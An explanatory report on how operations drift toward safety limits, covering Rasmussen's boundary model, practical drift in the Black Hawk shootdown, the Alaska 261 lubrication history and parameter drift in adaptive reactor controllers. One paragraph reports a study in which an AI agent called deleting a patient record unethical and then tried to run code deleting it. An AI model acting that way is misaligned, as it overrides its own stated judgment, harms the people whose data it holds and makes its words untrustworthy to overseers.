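# Drift toward safety limits in systems run by adaptive and learning controllers

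## What is a learning controller, and what can drift?

In safety science, drift is the gradual movement of an operation away from the conditions its designers planned for and toward conditions in which accidents happen. The best-known accounts, by Jens Rasmussen and Scott Snook, describe how staff under pressure to save money and effort depart from the plan in small steps, none of which looks dangerous by itself. Automatic controllers raise a similar concern because some change their own settings while running a plant, and others are periodically replaced by versions fitted to newer data. Machine-driven drift occurs when such changes move the plant toward a safety limit and no person chose that movement.

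### A reactor that must stay below 100 °C

This example uses an invented chemical reactor with illustrative numbers. A reaction inside a steel vessel gives off heat, which cooling water removes as it runs through a jacket around the vessel. The contents must stay below 100 °C, because above that temperature the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The only reason to run the reactor near 100 °C is that hotter contents react faster and so make more product per hour.

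A thermometer reads the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature it has to hold, which is 90 °C here, and opens the coolant valve further if the reading is too high or closes it a little if the reading is too low. The valve changes the temperature, the thermometer reads the new value, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback control. The commonest version, the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), computes the valve movement u from the error e, the gap between reading and set point:

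u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The multipliers Kp, Ki and Kd are the controller's parameters, or gains. If the gains are too low, the reactor recovers slowly from a disturbance, and if they are too high, the temperature swings back and forth around the set point.

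A person or a controller also has to choose the 90 °C set point. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) separates regulatory control, which holds a variable at its set point, from set-point scheduling, which moves the set point to suit economic aims. The reactor has both. The PID loop operates the coolant valve, and a second controller above it is allowed to change the set point and the feed rate. Its designers reward this second controller for throughput, so its score rises with the amount of product made per hour.

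Several protections back up the controllers. An alarm sounds at 95 °C. At 98 °C, an automatic shutdown, separate from the controllers, cuts the feed and opens the cooling fully. An operator also watches the screens and can take over by hand. People still typically operate or supervise chemical processes, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025).

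The reactor's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed it and showed it to be safe. If they tested feed rates up to some maximum, a reactor running above that maximum has left its envelope even if its temperature is only 85 °C. The safety margin is the distance between the system's current condition and the point at which it becomes unsafe. If that point is 100 °C, a reactor at 90 °C has a margin of ten degrees. Bloor and colleagues express this kind of limit as a requirement that the controller keep the plant inside the permitted conditions with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the small chance of a violation that the designers accept. A controller built to that formula gets no extra reward for staying further from the limit than δ requires.

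### Four kinds of controller

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write an adaptive controller as a pair of equations, and the pair can sort other controllers too:

u = C₁(θ, φ, t)

dθ/dt = C₂(θ, φ, t)

Here φ is the data available at time t, u is the action, and θ is the set of parameters. C₁ turns data into an action, and C₂ changes the parameters.

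A fixed controller has no C₂. An engineer chooses the gains, and they stay as they are until an engineer chooses again.

An adaptive controller has a C₂ that somebody wrote down in advance as a mathematical rule. Drenick and Shahbender, who borrowed the word from biology in 1957, meant by it a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues proposed a year later, is an early example:

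dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

In this rule, e is the plant's output minus the output of a reference model, which describes how the designers want the plant to behave, and k sets how fast the gain changes. If θ is the gain on the coolant valve and the reactor is running hotter than the reference, e is positive. A higher gain would lower the temperature, so ∂e/∂θ is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and the gain rises. The gain keeps changing until the error disappears or until changing the gain would no longer affect the error. Methods of this kind are called model reference adaptive control. A self-tuning controller instead first estimates from the running data how the plant responds (for example, how many degrees a given valve movement lowers the temperature) and then recomputes the gains from that estimate.

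A learned controller gets its parameters from data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the usual trial-and-error method, a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each, and adjusts its parameters to favor the actions that scored well. θ is then often the weights of a neural network, and no engineer can tell what a single weight does by looking at it. If the developers stop the learning before the controller goes into service, they switch off C₂ and the controller is frozen. It still responds to every change in temperature, but its response to a given set of readings stays the same. The plant can still change. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a neural controller that its developers trained thoroughly for one state of a plant, which then changes in a way that nobody anticipated. They write that how to guarantee that the controller and the changed plant together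 stay within bounds is an open problem.

If the learning algorithm keeps running in service, the controller learns online and its parameters keep changing. This is mathematically close to adaptive control, and Sutton and colleagues titled a 1992 paper *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. For classical adaptive rules, theorists can prove that the plant's behaviour stays bounded, given some prior knowledge of the plant and limits on the disturbances. For a deep network, Annaswamy and Fradkov knew of no guarantee even that the weights converge. The two usually have different aims as well. An adaptive rule closes the gap between the temperature and a target that someone else chose, while a learning controller rewarded for throughput can raise its score by moving the target.

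### Which kinds industry uses

PID loops make up more than 95% of control loops in the process industries, by an older estimate that *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats. They are popular because they are simple and robust and need little modelling of the plant, according to *Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2026). PID loops can have adaptive gains, so the 95% figure is not an exact count of fixed controllers, but tuning by hand remains common. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how technicians still set up the controllers of industrial drives by trial and error, decades-old rules of thumb or relay autotuning. In relay autotuning, the controller makes the plant oscillate briefly and calculates the gains from the oscillation.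 Conventional tuning assumes a plant that does not change, but most industrial plants do, so somebody has to keep retuning the controller. This is the main objection to conventional tuning in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controls.

The same review lists model reference and self-tuning control for plants that need explicit adaptation. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) describes both as still central to online adaptive control. These sources describe the methods available to engineers, but the share of plants that run adaptive controllers remains unclear.

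A few chemical plants now use learned controllers. One is the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, where operators used to adjust two valves on a purification column about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, reports that engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Operators then spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and the plant has now used it for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Much as with the reactor, rule-based limits confine the controller, the existing alarms and interlocks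 (automatic cut-outs) stay active, and operators can switch the controller off.

A more ambitious installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers jointly run the removal of acid gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) gives the companies' first results, including 10–15% less steam use, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The American and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, note in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025) that some modern local controllers also run small frozen models, pre-trained for jobs such as spotting anomalies. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

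The ENEOS controller is probably frozen between versions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that went into operation in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. It also describes plant staff building another version and planning to return to the current one if it failed. This is periodic retraining, in which a new fixed version replaces the old one. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global states outright that the parameters stay fixed between versions, and a promotional article in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) calls the same method "constantly learning". Yokogawa's account deserves more weight because it gives dates and describes separate versions.

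On present evidence, online learning in service is limited to research. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess controller that trained first on an approximate model and then continued training online to fit the true process. They also describe a scheme in which a learning program keeps updating a plant model as the catalyst loses activity. There is no clear public evidence of an industrial plant that lets its controller learn this way in routine operation.

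A plant that replaces its controller at each yearly shutdown gets one new set of parameters a year, and engineers can test it against the old set before using it. A reactor controller that updated itself every minute would go through 1,440 sets a day. Small changes from periodic retraining can still add up. If each yearly version runs the reactor half a degree warmer than the last, the set point rises from 90 °C to 95 °C in ten years, and each of the ten replacements may have passed its test.

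### What people mean by "drift"

Snook calls the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure practical drift. For example, the reactor's procedure might require the operator to record a cause each time the 95 °C alarm sounds, but after a year of harmless alarms, operators silence it without recording anything. Rasmussen's related idea, migration toward the boundary, is that pressure to reduce cost and effort moves work toward the limit of safe performance.

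In parameter drift, noise or disturbance slowly moves the controller's estimates in θ away from useful values. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that an adaptive controller can bring a plant's output to its target while the controller's parameters settle on wrong values. In some systems, a bounded disturbance is enough to make the parameters drift without limit. The temperature may look good while either happens, so an operator who watches only the temperature chart would have no reason to suspect a problem.

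Concept drift is a change in the statistics of the data, so that readings in service, or what they imply about the right action, no longer match the training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC call the resulting loss of accuracy "AI model drift" and add that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. In the reactor, the cause might be an ageing catalyst or a new supplier's feedstock. Concept drift matters for safety limits mainly through its effects on controllers and operators. A frozen controller keeps responding to readings as it did before the change. An adaptive or online-learning controller changes its parameters in response, perhaps badly, and operators may invent a workaround that no procedure covers.

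The word "drift" has recently been applied to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses "safety drift" for an agent that refuses a request in words and then acts against its refusal. In one trial, an agent was asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun". It replied that this would be unethical and illegal, read the database file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The study was small, with four tasks and seven models that are no longer current. It falls outside the subject of this report because the agents did not learn during the trials. Each episode lasted at most ten turns, and the model's parameters did not change.

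The term "machine-driven drift" applies only when the controller's own learning or retraining moves the plant toward a limit. Parameter drift and concept drift can occur without such movement. For example, parameters can wander without bringing the reactor closer to 100 °C, and a change in the feedstock can make the reaction milder.

Safety assessors can use two scales from the sociologist Charles Perrow to describe how prone a system is to accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Coupling is tighter when there is less slack, time or substitution between one part's failure and its effect on the next. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect AI to raise a plant's score on both scales, since it usually makes the system more complex and can tie actions more tightly together. An assessor could score the reactor on the day its new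 controller starts up, but the controller may keep changing for years while the score stays the same. Does a controller that keeps learning move a system toward its limits in a way that a one-time score would miss?

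## Why do organisations move toward their safety limits?

Researchers developed the theory of drift by studying people, but Jens Rasmussen, who did most to shape it, came to the subject from control engineering. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Comparing the designs with accident records led the group to study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, and finally managers and lawmakers. The group often found that people adapted to a safety improvement in ways that offset it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) therefore proposed treating the whole organisation as a control system that keeps adapting, and studying the pressures on it.

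Rasmussen wanted to know what shapes everyday working practice, because he thought human error, the usual explanation at the time, explained little. Accident reviews often named it as a deciding factor in 70–80% of cases. But staff practically never follow written rules to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly that. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule, usually by doing what everyone did every day.

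### Three boundaries and two pressures

Each way of running the reactor, with its own temperature, feed rate and number of checks per shift, can be shown as a point on a map. Rasmussen draws three boundaries around the usable part. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the plant costs more to run than it earns. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the crew has more to do than it can or will do. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the crew loses control of the process, and if it cannot regain control, an accident may follow.

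People have a lot of freedom inside these boundaries, and two pressures, which Rasmussen calls gradients, affect how they use it. Managers create a cost gradient by asking for more output for less money. The effort gradient comes from staff, who find that most jobs can be done in an easier way. *Going Solid*, a paper that applies the model to patient safety, describes these gradients as pushing operations away from economic failure and overwork, and therefore toward the accident boundary.

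The movement also depends on variation in how people work. One shift is short of staff, another has a late batch to finish, and somebody on a third tries a shortcut. Rasmussen compares these local variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. They go in every direction, but people tend to keep the ones that save money or work, so an organisation can move closer to its limit without anyone deciding that it should. Reinforcement learning similarly tries different actions and favours those that earn more reward, which makes Rasmussen's model a natural starting point for studying learning controllers.

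Rasmussen gives no equations, but a small calculation with invented numbers shows why people miss this kind of movement. Suppose that changes in the crew's habits randomly raise or lower the reactor's usual temperature by about σ = 0.5 °C a week, while output pressure raises it by d = 0.05 °C a week. After n weeks, output pressure has added d·n degrees, and the random changes have typically moved the temperature by σ√n. In the first week, the random change is about ten times as large as the rise from output pressure. The two become equal after n = (σ/d)² = 100 weeks, when each amounts to 5 °C. In those two years or so, output pressure alone would have raised the reactor from 90 °C to its 95 °C alarm, without standing out from the random changes in any single week.

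A safety campaign pushes the other way, and Rasmussen calls it a counter-gradient. It makes people treat the boundary as closer than it is, which leaves some room for error. The cost and effort gradients remain, so the campaign works only while somebody keeps it up.

### How layered defences hide the movement

Hazardous plants have several independent protections so that no single failure causes a disaster. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps triggering a reactor's automatic shutdown unnecessarily, and a maintenance team disconnects the sensor until a spare part arrives. The reactor is at 90 °C, where it doesn't need the shutdown, so nothing happens. It makes as much product as before, or more, since the false shutdowns have stopped. Rasmussen argues that breaking one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, so people get no signal that they have moved closer to the safety limit.

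Meanwhile, the operators may have got into the habit of silencing the 95 °C alarm. This becomes dangerous once somebody disconnects the shutdown that made it tolerable. How far one group can safely move toward the limits depends on what other groups have already done, often in departments it never speaks to. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay systematically where cost pressure dominates.

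Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had excess loads and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and put its crews under time pressure. The docking procedure also changed. These people were cutting costs or saving time within their own jobs, and none of them could see how the changes combined. An ordinary variation in one person's behaviour was then enough to set off the accident. He thought that if a safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would very likely have set off an accident later. He explained the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl in the same way.

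### Making the boundary visible

Lowering the reactor's set point to 85 °C would widen the margin, but Rasmussen expected people to use up any such extra room, as drivers had done with anti-lock brakes. Traffic psychologists call this risk homeostasis. A redesign can even leave a plant less safe if it makes the loss of control more sudden, because the crew then has less chance to recover.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to find the boundary, show it to the people doing the work and let them learn to cope near it. The reactor example uses a fixed limit of 100 °C for simplicity. In a real vessel, the temperature at which cooling can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it could depend on the feed rate, the coolant temperature and the dirt in the jacket. If a screen showed that temperature next to the actual one, the crew could see the margin shrink on a hot day. Rasmussen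 wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and he applied this to managers and regulators as well as machines.

He went further and suggested that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because people under pressure will erode the excess in unpredictable ways. Suppose one plant has a rule that caps the temperature at 80 °C, which everybody considers absurd, and its crews run at anything from 84 to 96 °C. Another plant runs steadily at 92 °C, below a limit that its engineers have measured. Only the second plant's managers know their margin. Their plant also makes more product than one that really stayed at 80 °C.

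Lando, Henriqson and Rodrigues argue in *Ethical outcomes in research* that research on safety indicators and acceptable limits can encourage organisations to move closer to boundaries whose position is unknown. The objection seems fair, because Rasmussen offers no data for his claim, which depends heavily on the boundary being known. He thought that predictive risk analysis could locate the boundary for power stations and chemical plants, although engineers had mostly used such analysis to get new installations accepted. For less structured work, he called locating it a research problem. Even in a chemical plant, a limit calculated at start-up may be wrong after the catalyst or the feedstock has changed.

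### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and the crews were experienced. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a team of controllers aboard, was responsible for both flights. Investigators spent two years on the case and found no single cause. One official familiar with their work said there had been more than 130 mistakes.

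Leveson, Allen and Storey recount the events in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone about an hour before the fighters, although a written order required fighters to sweep the area first. The Army helicopters had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopters were transmitting the identification code for flights in Turkey because their pilots did not know that the zone had a separate one. When the lead F-15 queried the helicopters electronically, it did not get the reply that would have marked them as friendly. Its pilot flew past to look and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters of a Russian type, and the two fighters fired on them.

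Snook developed the idea of practical drift in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain this accident. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014), an undergraduate thesis, describes Snook's theory as a cycle. Its stages differ in how much the units depend on one another and in whether people follow written rules or do what their own task requires.

| Stage | Dependence between units | What people act on | Result |
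|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High, because designers plan for the worst case | Written rules | The rules fit the situation that the designers imagined |
| Early practice | Low on most days | Written rules | The rules demand more coordination than the work needs |
| Local practice | Low | Needs of their own task | Each unit settles into a routine that works, and every quiet day reinforces it |
| Failure | Suddenly high | Needs of their own task | The units need a common procedure that they no longer practise |

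The local routines can last for years because they suit ordinary work better than the rules do. People in each unit assume the other units follow the written procedure, even though they have stopped following it themselves. That assumption does little harm until a rare event makes the units depend on one another again. After an accident, organisations tend to add more rules, which widens the gap between the rules and ordinary work and restarts the cycle. This account is also a criticism of Perrow's treatment of coupling as a fixed property of a system, because it describes dependence between units as rising and falling.

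Leveson and colleagues treat the same event as a failure of control. In their method, each level of an organisation has to enforce a safety constraint on the level below. Here the levels run from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft, and the constraint at the bottom is that nobody may fire on friendly aircraft. At each level the analyst looks for what went wrong with the control, such as a bad or missing order, a controller's mistaken picture of the situation, or feedback that never arrived.

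This approach changes the explanation of some of the mistakes. The helicopter pilots stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone. Their commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because Army helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios, so it was not necessarily careless. A written order required F-15 pilots to switch off the anti-jamming mode when they talked to several types of aircraft without the new radios, but it did not list Black Hawks. If both crews had followed their instructions, they could not have spoken to each other even on the right frequency.

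The commander of the task force believed that coordination was working. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to him to be following them properly. He also flew F-16 fighters, and because he saw the helicopters' schedule at F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received it. The head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron had no such reason to ask for it and never did. Because the F-16 squadron had sensibly obtained the schedule for itself, the commander did not notice a problem that he could have fixed.

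Snook and Leveson's team disagree about why the AWACS controller for flights on their way to the zone did not hand the helicopters over to the controller for the zone. Snook cites a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two. Leveson's team replies that crews normally kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two sat side by side. The helicopters usually stayed only briefly, near the edge of the zone, so two handovers per trip probably seemed wasteful. Leveson's team relies on drift more than Snook does here, and its explanation is more convincing because a broken terminal cannot explain what crews did when the terminal worked.

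The operation had run for over three years without an accident while local fixes made up for poor control from above. Snook's cycle explains why such fixes appear and last. The control analysis is more useful for prevention because it shows that nobody was checking whether the local fixes were still safe in combination.

### When the rule itself moves

In the Black Hawk case, practice moved away from the written orders. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a different process in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, and as shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Rasmussen describes what pushes people toward the boundary, and Vaughan adds a reason they do not notice: they judge each departure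 against the last one they accepted, so a reactor crew that has accepted 93 °C has to justify only one more degree to run at 94 °C.

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker draws on Rasmussen, Snook and Vaughan for his idea of drift into failure, a slow movement of operations toward the edge of their safety envelope. His main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. In the tail of an MD-80, a nut travels up and down a large screw to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, which controls the aircraft's pitch. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wears away. On flight 261, the assembly and a backup tube inside the screw both failed, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft.

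The manufacturer, Douglas, recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours when it launched the earlier DC-9, which had the same mechanism. Dekker tracks this interval over the next three decades.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (every eight months, with no limit on hours) |

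The final interval was more than eight times the lower of the original figures, but no step after 1985 added more than about 60%. Some steps did not require a decision about the screw. In 1985 mechanics greased it every 700 hours, at every second "B check", a routine inspection done every 350 hours. In 1987 the interval between B checks rose to 500 hours, which raised the lubrication interval to 1,000 hours. Longer intervals between checks had the same effect in 1991 and 1994, after the task had moved to another type of check.

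Committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators developed the maintenance standards, and Dekker stresses that each decision made sense locally. The case differs from practical drift because the rule itself changed. An auditor who compared the scheduled interval with the current rule would have found no violation. Only a comparison with the original 300 hours would have shown the change. Similarly, engineers who test each new version of a controller only against the last one can miss how far it has moved from the original.

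Dekker also explains why the people involved thought they were doing well. An airline can measure what it saves by greasing a screw less often, and it gets the saving at once, but it cannot easily measure how much safety it has given up. Each safe landing looks like evidence that the longer interval is fine, although it may be due more to luck or to factors outside the airline's control. In the reactor, the extra product from running at 93 °C would show up in the week's figures, while the loss of three degrees of margin would have no effect until the crew needed them.

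Dekker considers incident reports a poor guide to drift because people don't report conditions they see as normal. Mechanics greased the screw through two small access panels, often at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck. One of them wore a head lamp so he could see. He had no reason to report any of this, because the job was always done that way. Dekker concludes that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow normal work rather than incidents.

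### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

All these cases start from an accident, so an investigator can pick out the decisions that led to it and overlook those that led nowhere. Leveson and colleagues write that the habit of not handing over helicopters had "probably" evolved for the sake of efficiency. They infer this change from the practice they found after the accident, without records of how it developed. They also report that nobody had ever written a procedure for handling helicopters in the zone, and that crews had adapted their methods for fixed-wing aircraft as best they could. Without a written procedure for comparison, it is hard to say how far practice had drifted.

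A related objection is that drift theory may be impossible to refute. A theorist can say that any organisation that has an accident drifted across the boundary, and that any organisation without one has not reached it yet. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* presents the drift toward the boundary as a natural tendency that Rasmussen observed. He drew on accident records and field studies, but his 1997 paper does not measure how fast or how often working organisations move toward it.

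Computer simulation answers part of this objection. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's account into a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities build up, run down and feed back on one another. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organisation's boundary of acceptable performance drifts, and the organisation can end up operating at very high risk of catastrophe. This matches Rasmussen's description in a variety of scenarios, so his account is at least coherent, and the forces he named are enough to produce the drift. However, the modellers built those forces in, so the match does not show how strong they are in a real company. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, use the same technique to describe common flaws in safety culture, which investigators can then look for in accidents.

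The theory can be refuted only if someone specifies a quantity, a limit and a direction before anything goes wrong. For example, one could predict that in plants under strong cost pressure and little opposing pressure, the average temperature will creep toward the limit over five years. If it stayed steady in many of these plants, that would count against the theory. A single steady plant would not be enough, because Rasmussen says only that migration is "very likely".

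Dekker accepts that the faults look obvious only in hindsight, but says we need to explain why competent people saw nothing wrong at the time. This is reasonable, but it can make the theory harder to test if an absence of warnings starts to count as evidence of drift. The cases also contain more warnings than he suggests, and some drift is visible at the time to people who lack the authority or motive to stop it. Six months before the shootdown, Black Hawk pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. A week before it, the Air Force held a group safety meeting because so many lapses in flight discipline had led to close calls. Douglas received reports of unexpectedly fast thread wear after only a year of DC-9 flights. Dekker limits his claim about incidents to very safe systems, and a military operation may not qualify, but the wear reports come from his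 own main example.

Departing from procedure can also be an improvement. Bisbey notes that it leads to innovation in some industries, and Rasmussen cites studies of nuclear plants in which operators repeatedly modified their instructions, often for good reasons given their workload and available time. The F-16 squadron that obtained the helicopters' schedule made both its own pilots and the helicopter crews safer, while the handover shortcut saved effort but removed a protection. Both were local adaptations, so counting deviations from the rules would not distinguish them. They differ in how they changed the distance to the accident boundary, and judging whether a change is good or bad therefore requires knowing roughly where that boundary is. Rasmussen's remedy and a fair test of his theory both require the same information.

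Field measurements of that distance are scarce. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that practical drift lacked direct empirical research and that everything known about it came from looking back at accidents. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains why the distance is hard to measure even in software, where data are plentiful. Many useful signals, such as how a team divides its effort, are shares of a whole, so one share can fall merely because another has grown. Standard methods for spotting anomalies can confuse such a harmless trade-off with growing risk. Engineers also rebuild software so often that a model of its normal behaviour may be out of date before a rare accident occurs. Krasnovsky has so far only proposed a solution to these problems.

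Alaska Airlines came close to having such a measurement. Its mechanics periodically pressed on the screw assembly with a special fixture and measured the play between screw and nut, which shows directly how far the thread has worn. The interval between these checks had also grown, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. At the last check on the accident aircraft, in 1997, the play was 0.040 inches, the permitted maximum. Staff measured again, got a lower figure and released the aircraft without replacing any parts. A single figure meant little, because the readings varied widely and the airline's only fixture was homemade and did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. A series of readings might have shown the wear progressing, but the mechanics did not have to keep them.

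## How can an adaptive controller become unstable after a long quiet period?

The organisations in the previous section moved toward accidents while their usual figures looked fine. An adaptive controller can do the same without any pressure to save money. It holds a plant on target for months while its parameters slowly move toward values at which the plant would be unstable. Then the output swings widely for a short time and settles again. Control engineers call the slow movement parameter drift and the sudden swings bursting.

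An adaptive controller estimates how the plant responds and, at the same time, uses its latest estimate to control the plant. To estimate well, it has to vary its actions and measure the results, which conflicts with keeping the output still. In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum described the ideal compromise, dual control, as a mixture of probing to learn about the plant and caution to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding the right mixture a huge challenge.

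### Why steady running gives the controller little to learn from

Suppose the controller holds the reactor at exactly 90 °C, as its operators want, and the log shows the same temperature and coolant flow every minute. An engineer could read off the flow that holds the reactor at 90 °C, but not how far the temperature would fall if the valve opened wider, because it never did. Another thousand identical readings would add nothing, so the steady operation that operators want makes the effect of the valve hard to estimate.

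Theorists call sufficient variety in the signals persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the list of signals that the estimator uses at time t. It is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α I, with the integral running from t to t + T.

Here φφᵀ is a square matrix with one row and one column for each parameter, and I is the identity matrix. A vector w of length 1 can describe any combination of the parameters, such as their sum or difference. The condition requires the integral of (wᵀφ)² over every window to be at least α for every such w, so the data must keep providing information about every combination for as long as the plant runs.

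Signals can keep moving without satisfying the condition. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example φ = (sin t, −sin t) in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*. Both signals oscillate forever, but the second is always minus the first, so the data determine only the difference between the two parameters.

Annaswamy and Fradkov report that, in the standard linear designs, the estimates reach their true values if and only if there is persistent excitation. The output can reach its target without persistent excitation, which they see as an advantage because a controller can behave well before it has finished learning.

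### A reactor with two unknown parameters

Annaswamy and Fradkov illustrate the danger with a small example from Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). The plant's output y at the next step depends on its present output and on the control action u:

y(k+1) = a · y(k) + b · u(k)

The example reactor fits this form if y = 1 represents 90 °C and y = 2 represents the 100 °C limit, so a change of 0.1 in y is one degree. Suppose each step lasts one minute, negative u means cooling, a = 2 and b = 1. If the cooling doesn't change, any deviation from 90 °C then doubles every minute, as it might in a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter.

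The controller doesn't know a and b. It uses two adjustable parameters, θ1 and θ2, and a target y*, which is 1 here:

u(k) = −θ1 · y(k) + θ2 · y*

The ideal values are θ1 = a/b = 2 and θ2 = 1/b = 1. Putting the control formula into the plant equation gives

y(k+1) = (2 − θ1) · y(k) + θ2

The output stays at 1 whenever θ2 = θ1 − 1, so infinitely many pairs of θ1 and θ2 hold the reactor at exactly 90 °C. The pairs differ in how the reactor responds to a disturbance, because each step multiplies any deviation from 90 °C by g = 2 − θ1. Deviations die out if g is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range.

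| θ1 | θ2 | g | Temperature without a disturbance | What remains of a 1 °C deviation after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 90 °C | Nothing (it disappears after one minute) |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 90 °C | 0.001 °C |
| 2.9 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 90 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 3.05 | 2.05 | −1.05 | 90 °C | 1.63 °C |

These figures are calculated with the estimates held fixed during the ten minutes. When g is negative, the controller overcorrects, so the temperature alternates between above and below the target. In the last row, each overshoot is 5% larger than the one before.

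A log of steady running is not enough to distinguish these rows, since it contains only y = 1 and u = −1. These values imply that a − b = 1, which is true of the actual plant but also of a plant with a = 3 and b = 2. In the integral condition, φ is always (−1, 1), so the data determine the difference between θ1 and θ2 but give no information about their sum.

### How the estimates reach the edge

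After each step, the controller compares the action it took with the action that its formula would have prescribed if the output it actually got had been the target. It then changes the estimates to reduce the difference:

new θ = old θ + γ · φ · (u − φᵀθ) / (c + φᵀφ)

Here φ contains the negative of the previous output, followed by the new output. γ sets the speed of learning, and the positive constant c limits the size of the steps. When the output is on target, the bracket is zero and learning stops. The estimates can therefore settle at θ1 = 2.9 and θ2 = 1.9 soon after start-up and stay there. The temperature is then at 90 °C, but deviations shrink by only 10% a minute.

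A pulse of disturbance can then make the parameters drift until g passes −1, as Annaswamy and Fradkov describe. A slow change in the plant can have the same effect. Suppose the catalyst ages and a falls from 2 to 1.7 over a year. To keep the temperature at 90 °C, the controller now needs θ2 = θ1 − 0.7. Because φ is (−1, 1), the update rule changes both estimates by the same amount in opposite directions, which takes θ1 from 2.9 to 2.75 and θ2 from 1.9 to 2.05. The multiplier g is now 1.7 − 2.75 = −1.05, so the reactor is unstable even though the reaction has become milder and the temperature has stayed at 90 °C all year.

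An operator watching the distance to 100 °C would have seen ten degrees throughout, even as g moved closer to −1. The only clue was that small deviations took longer to die out, which engineers may be able to use as a warning sign. The estimates drift because the data no longer constrain them, not because of the cost and effort pressures Rasmussen described.

### The burst

With g at −1.05, a disturbance of 0.1 °C grows by 5% a minute. If the estimates did not change, the swings would reach 5 °C after about 80 minutes and set off the 95 °C alarm. The automatic shutdown at 98 °C would follow about ten minutes later. Without the shutdown, the temperature would reach 100 °C roughly 14 minutes after the alarm, so a crew that had seen steady readings for a year would have only that long to understand what was happening.

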